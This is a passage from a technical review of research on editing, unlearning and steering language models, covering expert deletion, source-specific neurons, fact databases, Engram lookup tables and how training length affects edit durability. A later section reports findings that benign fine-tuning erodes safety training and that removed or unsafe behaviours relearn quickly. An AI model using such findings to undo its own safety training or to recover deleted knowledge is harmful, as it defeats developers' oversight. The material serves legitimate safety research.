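With more experts, deleting one may do less damage to unrelated abilities. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) tested this in image classifiers by removing one expert at a time and checking which classes the model stopped recognizing. With 32 experts, one handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. As the number rose to 1,024, the damage from removing an expert became steadily more concentrated in a single class. But language has far more topics than an image classifier has classes. With 30,000 topics and 128 experts, each expert would have to cover more than 200 topics on average, even if every topic used only one expert. There seems to be no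 comparable deletion test on language models that differ only in their number of experts.

### Changing facts and steering through experts

Editing a fact is harder when several experts produce the answer together. If an editor changes only one expert, and that expert supplies 20% of a layer's output for the Space Needle, the change to the expert must be five times as large as the correction the layer needs. If the same expert supplies 60% of the layer's output for another fact, and its key for that fact overlaps fully with the edited key, the layer's output for that fact shifts by three times the correction.

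An edit can also change which experts later layers use, because their routers read the altered residual stream. *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. It spreads each correction over the experts that the model already uses for the fact, solving for one expert's change at a time. Like AlphaEdit, it restricts each change to directions that the model rarely uses on ordinary text, so routing should stay nearly the same for other inputs.

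They made 1,000 edits, in batches of 50, to two models:

| Model and test set | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Unrelated prompts before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, false facts | 99.3% | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, false facts | 95.9% | 44.1% | 84.5% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, ZsRE | 84.5% | 78.0% | 40.9% | 42.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, ZsRE | 81.7% | 68.4% | 28.0% | 32.6% |

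On ZsRE, the scores on unrelated prompts went up, so the edits must have changed some of those answers too. The method did much better overall than fine-tuning and the other baselines, but the comparison did not include versions of MEMIT or AlphaEdit adapted to experts.

Ordinary fine-tuning greatly changed routing on unrelated prompts. The sets of experts used before and after editing had a similarity of 25% to 31%, where 100% means identical sets. At 25%, nearly 5 of a token's 8 experts have changed. Gu and colleagues' method kept the similarity at 87% to 90%, which means about half of the tokens had one expert replaced. Without the restriction on directions, similarity was about 73%.

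These edits work despite the division into experts. The method changes many experts across five layers, and the paper doesn't compare the side effects with those in an equally capable dense model or test whether changing one expert affects only the subjects that expert handles.

Adjusting the router is another way to steer a model. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes a method that raises the router's scores for experts associated with English or Chinese while the model works in another language, such as Bengali or Swahili. The method applies only in the middle layers, and it raises scores more for experts that are more closely tied to the chosen language and more relevant to the current token. This changes which experts contribute but not what they have learned, so it couldn't add a new fact to the model.

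## Storing sources and facts so that each can be changed

Switching off a module or a group of experts removes a whole topic, but withdrawing one article or correcting one fact requires much smaller units. A network can't hold a separate module for each of several million articles, so some researchers give each source its own combination of neurons from a shared pool, which lets them switch off that source. Others keep facts in a table or database that the network reads from, where an editor can remove or replace them.

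### A combination of neurons for each source

Models can memorize text that is repeated often enough during training. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained a model on 20,000 children's stories and another 100 that they repeated 128 times each. When they searched for the neurons that held the repeated stories and switched those neurons off, the model also got worse at predicting new stories. They then tried a strict form of gradient routing, in which the repeated stories could change only certain neurons and all other stories could change only the rest. The model learned more slowly and came to depend on the memorizing neurons, so removing them still harmed the model.

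In their solution, memorization sinks, every story trains a set of shared neurons. In the first experiments, 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer were always on. The rest formed a pool, and each story always switched on the same 30% of that pool, chosen pseudo-randomly from the story's ID. Switching off the whole pool after training closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated text and the loss on new text in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, without making the models worse at new text.

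In NULLs (Natively Unlearnable LLMs), which Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) introduced in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, an experimenter can switch each source on or off separately. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated its roughly 6 million articles as separate sources. Each layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000, and the article's title determines which 100 of the pool it uses. Two articles therefore share

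100 × 100/8,000 = 1.25

pool neurons on average, and about 28% of pairs share none. No neuron belongs to a single article, since each one serves about 75,000 of them. Only the combination is distinctive.

Training determines which facts go into the pool, without anyone specifying them. Suppose a fact appears in only one article. Each time the model trains on that article, both the shared neurons and the article's 100 pool neurons learn a little of the fact. In between, every other article changes the shared neurons, but only about 1 in 80 changes any given pool neuron, so the shared neurons forget more of the fact. Once the pool neurons predict the fact well, they absorb it as a module does in gradient routing, and what the shared neurons had learned of it fades. A fact that appears in many articles stays in the shared neurons because each of those articles reinforces it.

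### What the model forgets with an article

Ghosal and colleagues tested recall with fill-in-the-blank questions. They counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer a higher probability, adjusted for length, than it gave several plausible wrong answers on average. To remove an article, they switched on the neurons of the article most similar to it instead of its own. They compared the results with a model retrained without the removed articles.

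| Type of fact | Where it appears | Retrained model | NULLs with the article off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Only in the target article | Doesn't know it | Mostly loses it |
| Inferred | Only in the target article, but related text gives it away | Knows it | Keeps it |
| Shared | In several articles | Knows it | Keeps it |

The researchers used the retrained model to sort the first two groups, so its results there are true by definition. They found that NULLs lost and kept the same groups of facts as the retrained model. Two methods that train a finished model to forget did worse because they weakened facts in related articles about as fast as facts in the target article.

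The researchers trained a second 1-billion-parameter model on web text, sorted into 5,000 clusters by meaning, and on the seven Harry Potter books, which they treated as one more source. Given the opening words of the first book, the model wrote about Hogwarts and Dudley when the books' neurons were on and about a city council meeting when they were off. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on part of the books with those neurons off, and it relearned the rest at about the same rate as a model never trained on them. A model treated with NPO, one of the forgetting methods, recovered within 10 training steps.

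This separation seems to do little harm to general performance. NULLs averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary transformer of equal size. But both models were weak, scoring 51% to 53% on a two-choice test where guessing gives 50%, so the separation could still hurt performance on harder tasks.

### Choosing a source for each question

A NULLs model must select which source's neurons to switch on before it answers. The proposed method averages the model's internal vectors for the prompt, compares the result with a stored average for each source, and picks the closest. It would pick only one source for a question about whether the Space Needle is taller than the Eiffel Tower, so the model might lack a fact that only another source gives. Ghosal and colleagues leave such questions to future work. They also supplied the correct article when they tested the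 model's factual recall, so the results don't measure how often it would choose correctly by itself.

In these tests, the researchers removed an article only by withholding its combination of neurons. The weights still contain the article, and anyone who has them and the rule for choosing neurons could work out the combination from the title. A developer could delete the article permanently by setting its 100 neurons to zero, but other articles use those neurons too. Each deletion removes on average 1.25% of the remaining pool, so about half of the pool would be left after 55 deletions. Permanent deletion is therefore practical for a few articles but not for thousands.

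NULLs also removes facts without replacing them. With the Space Needle's article turned off, the model would probably still place the tower in Seattle, because many other articles mention that it is there. Even if the model forgot the city, turning off the article would not make it answer "Paris". An editor could perhaps retrain the article's pool neurons on a rewritten version, but the researchers don't test this.

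### Looking facts up in a database

Replacing a fact is simplest if the model reads it from a database. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained models to do this from the start. (Later work calls them limited-memory language models.) An annotating model marked up about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia with lookups, which produced 54.6 million entries of the form

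(entity, relation) → value

such as (Napoleon, birth date) → August 15, 1769. During training, the model sees each value, but the loss ignores how well it predicts it, so it has little reason to memorize it. When the model writes, it produces a query, and a program finds the entry with the most similar wording and inserts its value into the text.

A 382-million-parameter model of this kind scored 31.9% for factual accuracy in short biographies, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text and 34.0% for Llama 2 7B. In a 1-billion-parameter version, deleting the entries about some fictional authors made the model forget those authors without affecting its other knowledge. Zhao and colleagues also propose replacing entries but don't measure the effect.

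Some facts still end up in the weights. The 382-million-parameter model could complete 38.5% of a set of factual sentences with the database switched off, and 58.1% with it on. Many of these sentences may be easy to guess, such as one where the missing part is an Indian man's occupation.

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, used a stricter test. They deleted facts, including versions of them under other names, then asked the model about them with the database on and off. With it off, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time. The weights may hold more than this suggests, since a model trained to look facts up could also answer badly when it can't. With the database on, the rate was 0.7% for the original database and 13.6% for one that contained many near-duplicates. For example, deleting the capital of the United States left an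 entry that gave Washington, D.C. as the seat of its government. With the near-duplicates, deletion lowered accuracy only from about 33% to 14%.

An editor therefore has to find every entry that leads to the old answer, which gets harder as the database grows. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) reports a related problem with its own fact store, where the model is more likely to retrieve a wrong entry when each question has more candidate entries. *Co-LMLM* (2026) points out that many facts don't fit the form of entity, relation and value. It replaces written queries with vectors that search an index of text passages, which covers more knowledge but loses the structured entries that make a single fact easy to change.

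### Memory slots inside the network

A memory layer keeps the store inside the network, so facts don't need a fixed form. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) replaced one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory layer of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, much like a feed-forward neuron, but the layer reads only a few slots for each token. Four attention-like heads each pick the 32 slots whose keys match best and add up their values, giving more weight to better matches.

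To teach the model a fact, the researchers train it on paraphrases but let only 500 slots change. They pick the slots with the highest

(share of the new text's reads that go to the slot) × log(1,001/(1 + n))

where n is how many of 1,000 batches of general text use that slot. If every batch uses it, the logarithm is zero, so slots that serve general purposes stay as they are.

After the model learned 1,000 trivia facts in a row, its score on a different set of factual questions dropped by 11%, compared with 71% with LoRA and 89% with fine-tuning of all the weights. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also reports little forgetting after adding memory layers to already trained models, so a developer may not need to train a new model from scratch.

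A typical fact involved 100 to 500 slots, not just one, although changing 25 to 100 was enough in the three examples Lin and colleagues show. Their experiments also add facts rather than replace ones the model already knows, and they measure broad forgetting, not changes to closely related facts.

### Lookup tables in large models

The most widely adopted of these designs is Engram, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, give the model a large table of vectors and use the last two or three tokens of the text to look up rows in it. A fixed rule called a hash turns each phrase into row numbers. Different phrases can land on the same row, so each phrase uses several rows from separate tables. The model then adds

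α · Wₑe

to the residual stream, leaving out a small smoothing step. Here e is the retrieved rows joined end to end, Wₑ is a learned matrix, and α is a gate between 0 and 1 that closes when the rows don't fit the context.

DeepSeek built Engram to add capacity with little extra computation, not to make editing easier. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram outperformed a mixture-of-experts model of equal size and computation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a larger model with 196 billion parameters in Engram's tables, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar component from another major developer. Large models may therefore gain an editable part as a side effect of efforts to add capacity.

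Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, tested this on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with tables of this kind. The rows for "Space Needle" are the same whether the text asks about the tower's city or its height, so there is no separate entry for its city. As in ROME, the editor first searches for a correction b that produces the new answer, here across several wordings of the fact. It then chooses a change uⱼ for each row j so as to minimize

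(sum over wordings) ‖(total change to the wording's rows) − b‖² + (sum over rows) λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

The penalty λⱼ is larger for short or common phrases, because more unrelated text uses their rows.

Suppose a wording uses one rare row with a penalty of 0.1 and one common row with a penalty of 1. The rare row receives 83% of the correction and the common row 8%. This protects other text, but a new wording that uses only the common row would get only 8% of the correction. If the editor includes five wordings that share the common row and each have their own rare row, the common row's share rises to 31%.

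The table shows the results of 2,000 edits with false facts, made in successive batches:

| Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |
| Fine-tuning the subject's rows | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
| MoEEdit (changes experts) | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |

Fine-tuning the subject's rows did as little harm to unrelated prompts as EngramEdit did, so most of this benefit seems to come from editing the table. The varied wordings mainly improved results on paraphrases. About 2% of the paraphrases used none of the rows changed for their fact, and these paraphrases accounted for half of the failures. Side effects also depended on shared phrases, since more than 92% of the new errors on unrelated prompts involved changed rows. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score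 on six general tasks.

These are some of the best results for replacing facts in any design built around separate storage, and they come from a full-scale language model. But Cai and colleagues tested only one model, so they can't show how the results change with model size.

A table helps only if the rest of the network can use what it stores. In *Writability and the Pathway*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) attached new tables to an already trained GPT-2 and taught it 50 invented facts from one sentence each. The model completed all 50 sentences, but when it was asked about the same facts in question form, only 5.3% of its replies contained the right answer. Training the shared matrices that read the table raised this to 28.7% but changed the model's other output more. Some of these answers may also have been lucky guesses.

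### Conclusions that a changed entry doesn't reach

A new entry can change a conclusion only if the model reads that entry while reaching the conclusion. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026) tested this in small networks trained on invented facts that combine in two steps, as when the Space Needle's city determines its country. Niu changed the first fact, kept only the edits that had worked, and then asked the two-step question.

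| Network | Share of two-step answers that changed correctly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0–3% |
| Transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly | 4–30% |
| Ordinary transformer with a shared memory | 71–96% |
| Repeated layers with a shared memory | 78–92% |

Niu found that the network with both repeated layers and a memory retrieves the first fact, then uses the result to look up the second in the same place where it would look for that fact by itself. Changing a fact there altered only about 0.1% to 1.5% of the answers about unrelated facts, but 5% to 50% of those about facts stored in the same part of the memory.

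These networks had to combine the facts, but a language model has probably also been trained on text that places the Space Needle in the United States, so it can name the country without looking up the city. A database can have the same problem if it lists the city and the country separately, since changing one entry doesn't change the other. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) replaced facts in an external knowledge base, and its models could use the new facts in multi-step reasoning without retraining. But the main tests used changed facts that didn't conflict with one another, so they didn't cover the harder case in which an old conclusion remains in the database.

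EngramEdit's advantage over other methods depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning. On questions that combine several facts, it was about as accurate as fine-tuning when the model answered directly, but almost three times as accurate as the best competing method when the model reasoned step by step. Cai and colleagues explain that writing an intermediate name makes the model look up the changed rows for that name, so a model that skips this step can miss the change.

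Values and habits have no single entry that a developer could change. A phrase such as "Space Needle" determines which rows the model reads, but a model can flatter a user in a conversation about anything, so flattery isn't tied to particular rows. In NULLs, a habit that appears across many sources would end up in the shared neurons, as widely repeated facts do. In Engram, switching off the table harms factual recall much more than the ability to understand and reason about a given text, which suggests that this ability depends mainly on the rest of the network. The division isn't complete, since adding Engram improved one test of general reasoning by 5.0 points and the knowledge test MMLU by only 3.4. Still, to make a model less flattering, a developer would have to steer or retrain the shared network, where behaviors can be as entangled as in any other model.

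## How longer and later training affects editability

Most comparisons of editing across models vary the number of parameters, but a model can also become more capable without growing. Epoch AI's *a rosetta stone for ai benchmarks* estimates that better software cuts the training compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. Newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer designs.

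Training after pretraining makes a model more capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), notes that pretraining loss, the error in predicting text, doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later and teaches a model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. According to a summary of his article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. GPT-4o and o1 also had about the same loss as each other but scored 127 and 142.5.

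No published study seems to have compared edits across pairs like these. The closest evidence comes from Ren and colleagues, who tested two 8-billion-parameter Llama models and found that AlphaEdit succeeded less often on the reasoning model than on the ordinary one. Researchers know more about how longer pretraining and fine-tuning affect models, though mostly from studies that made no edits.

### Longer pretraining at a fixed size

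In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B (about 1 billion parameters) saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same instruction data. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and by about 2% on standard benchmarks. Its overall performance matched that of a version with half as much pretraining.

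The 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, while the smaller model's decline began at about 2.5 trillion. If the decline depends on the number of tokens per parameter, the larger model would reach the same point at about 17.5 trillion. That is close to current practice, since Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was falling during the single run that produced the OLMo-1B copies, so the copies differed in learning rate as well as in length of training. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues trained new models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity.

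Suppose perplexity falls from 30 to 27 to 26 as training gets longer, while the noise adds 1, 2 and 5. The noisy models then have perplexities of 31, 29 and 31, so longer training eventually makes them worse. With stronger noise, this happens earlier in training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

Springer and colleagues explain this growing sensitivity with a simple network that multiplies two matrices and learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the squared error by σ², but it also gives the noise another way to do harm. With d dimensions and noise of variance γ² in every weight, the error of the noisy network changes by at least

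(2dγ² − σ)·σ

Learning any pattern weaker than 2dγ² therefore makes the noisy network worse. The experiments don't test whether this applies to rare facts in language models, but if those facts are weak patterns of this kind, a model that has learned more of them would be easier to damage.

### Sharpness and the learning rate

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe sensitivity in terms of how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. If a later change moves the weights by Δ, the loss on the original text rises by about

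½ΔᵀHΔ = ½‖Δ‖²κ

where H records the curvature in every direction and κ is the curvature along Δ. Doubling the curvature doubles the damage, and doubling the size of the change quadruples it.

The researchers trained models with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which favors flatter regions of the loss surface. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. In one test, they pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned them on code. Fine-tuning raised the loss on the original text by 0.1 for the model pretrained with SAM and by 0.5 for the model pretrained the ordinary way, although both learned the code equally well.

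SAM roughly doubles the compute needed for training, but using it only for a short phase at the end of pretraining gives much of the benefit. After 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, 50 billion tokens with SAM reduced OLMo-2-1B's forgetting during later training on mathematics by 31%.

Models trained with SAM also forgot less than ordinary models of the same size and pretraining loss. Better prediction therefore doesn't have to make a model more fragile, and developers may be able to reduce fragility without redesigning the network. Watts and colleagues mention fact editing as one reason for their work, but they used random noise as a stand-in for actual edits.

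Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the growing sensitivity to the falling learning rate. Simple gradient descent with learning rate η can't settle where the curvature is above 2/η, because each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. Halving the learning rate allows twice the curvature. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once it fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point in SmolLM3.

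Rofin and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the learning rate is the cause. In Springer and colleagues' controlled runs, sensitivity grew with the amount of training text even though the learning rate always ended at zero, so the final rate can't explain the trend. Longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, however, and that could contribute. Watts and colleagues found that lowering the rate only over the last 5% of training reduced later forgetting, even though lowering it over the last 20% gave the best pretraining loss.

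### Drifting back toward pretrained behavior

Fine-tuning can damage what a model learned in pretraining, but further training can also undo the fine-tuning. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models given more examples in the first round performed better at the start of the second, but declined faster during it. The decline slowed as they approached their pretrained behavior. Ji and colleagues call this tendency to return to pretrained behavior elasticity.

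They attribute it to the relative sizes of the datasets. If a model has to fit its pretraining text and a fine-tuning set k times smaller, a little new data should disturb its fit to the smaller set about k times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. Their proof treats the model as fitting all the data together, but real training happens in stages.

In Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial decline was faster in the larger models. It was also faster in later copies of TinyLlama, taken at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. The researchers conclude that elasticity grows with both model size and data, but leave measuring how strong the trend is to future work. But the second round of training taught the opposite behavior, so the faster decline may only mean that larger models learn that behavior from fewer examples. The TinyLlama copies may also differ in learning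 rate, as the OLMo-1B copies did.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, saw the same kind of reversal in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they avoided the problem of teaching the opposite behavior by fine-tuning safety-trained models on general instructions unrelated to safety. The models still became less safe, and did so faster if the safety data had been narrow, for example if every refusal followed one template.

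The drift can also undo unsafe training. Models that Huang and colleagues had trained to misbehave returned to normal after a few steps on harmless data. But when the researchers repeated the original training on models whose scores had returned to the starting level, the models that had received more of it the first time learned faster. Elasticity alone doesn't explain this, so a change that seems to have disappeared may leave something behind that makes it easier to restore.

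### From fine-tuning to a single edit

These results are only indirect evidence about small edits. Fine-tuning changes many weights in directions that depend on the training text, and random noise has no preferred direction. ROME changes one matrix, using an update designed to disturb ordinary inputs as little as possible, so the curvature in that direction could be far below average.

Suppose the average curvature is 20 in a model with short pretraining and 40 in one with long pretraining. A random change of length 0.1 then raises the loss by 0.1 in the first model and 0.2 in the second. An edit of the same length along a direction with curvature 1 in both models raises the loss by only 0.005 in each.

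Average loss would also barely change if an edit altered one neighboring fact, such as by moving Pike Place Market to Paris. A more sensitive model might need a smaller weight change to give the new answer, which would offset some of the extra damage. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would edit the same facts in OLMo-1B after 1.5, 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens of training and compare both efficacy and locality.

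### Edits after further training

Later training can weaken an edit without touching the matrix that contains it. ROME ties its correction to the subject's key k. If training in earlier layers changes that key to k′, the edited layer delivers only this share of the correction:

(kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

AlphaEdit's edits fade more under fine-tuning than MEMIT's do. Cheng and colleagues argue that AlphaEdit puts new facts in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without worsening the fine-tuning loss. Changes in the key could weaken the edits further. If only a tenth of the key's length lies in those directions, and fine-tuning shortens that part by 5% of the key's total length, the edit loses half its effect. An edit that responded equally to the whole key would lose only about 0.5%. The restriction that protects other facts may therefore make the edited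 fact less durable.

Fine-tuning can also make some failed edits work. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning all the weights on unrelated questions raised edit success by 3.4 percentage points.

Wen and Zhang found that edits lasted better when fine-tuning skipped the edited layer and changed more distant ones. They suspect that edited facts are fragile because each is stored in one layer and often comes from a single wording, while facts learned in training come from many wordings. Huang and colleagues' result on narrow data fits this explanation. Using varied wordings for an edit might therefore make it last longer as well as generalize better, but neither study tests this on edited facts.

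All of these tests use fine-tuning on examples. There seems to be no published test of whether edited facts survive reinforcement learning.

### Steering vectors and modules after further training

Steering vectors partly carry over between versions of a model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to improve models' performance in mathematics, then moved them from tuned models to their base models. In three base models, vectors from the instruction-tuned versions gave 28% to 38% of the improvement that the base models' own vectors gave. Vectors from mathematics-tuned versions gave 32% in one case and 74% in another. Developers would usually want transfer in the other direction, so that they could keep using an old vector after further tuning.

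Developers can avoid much of the problem for edits and vectors by making them after all other training is finished, or by redoing them afterward. For example, recomputing a difference-in-means vector for the final model requires little more than running the same examples through it. But structure that developers build into a model during pretraining has to survive all later training.

The best evidence that editability can survive later training comes from REX, whose removable experts kept hazardous biology largely separate during instruction tuning as long as the experts stayed attached. Modules in GRAM and Selective Gradient Masking have been tested against deliberate attempts to relearn the removed topic, but not against instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Further training improved steering in Steerling-8B, but part of that training taught the model to respond to injected concepts.

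No published study seems to have tested whether the parts of a weight-sparse language model, Oskin's logical units or EMO's groups of experts stay as separate after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning would quickly make many of a sparse model's zero weights nonzero unless the training program kept resetting them. Oskin's units depend on penalties during training, so a developer might have to keep applying those penalties in later training. Fine-tuning can't change facts stored in an external database, but it could make the model worse at looking them up.
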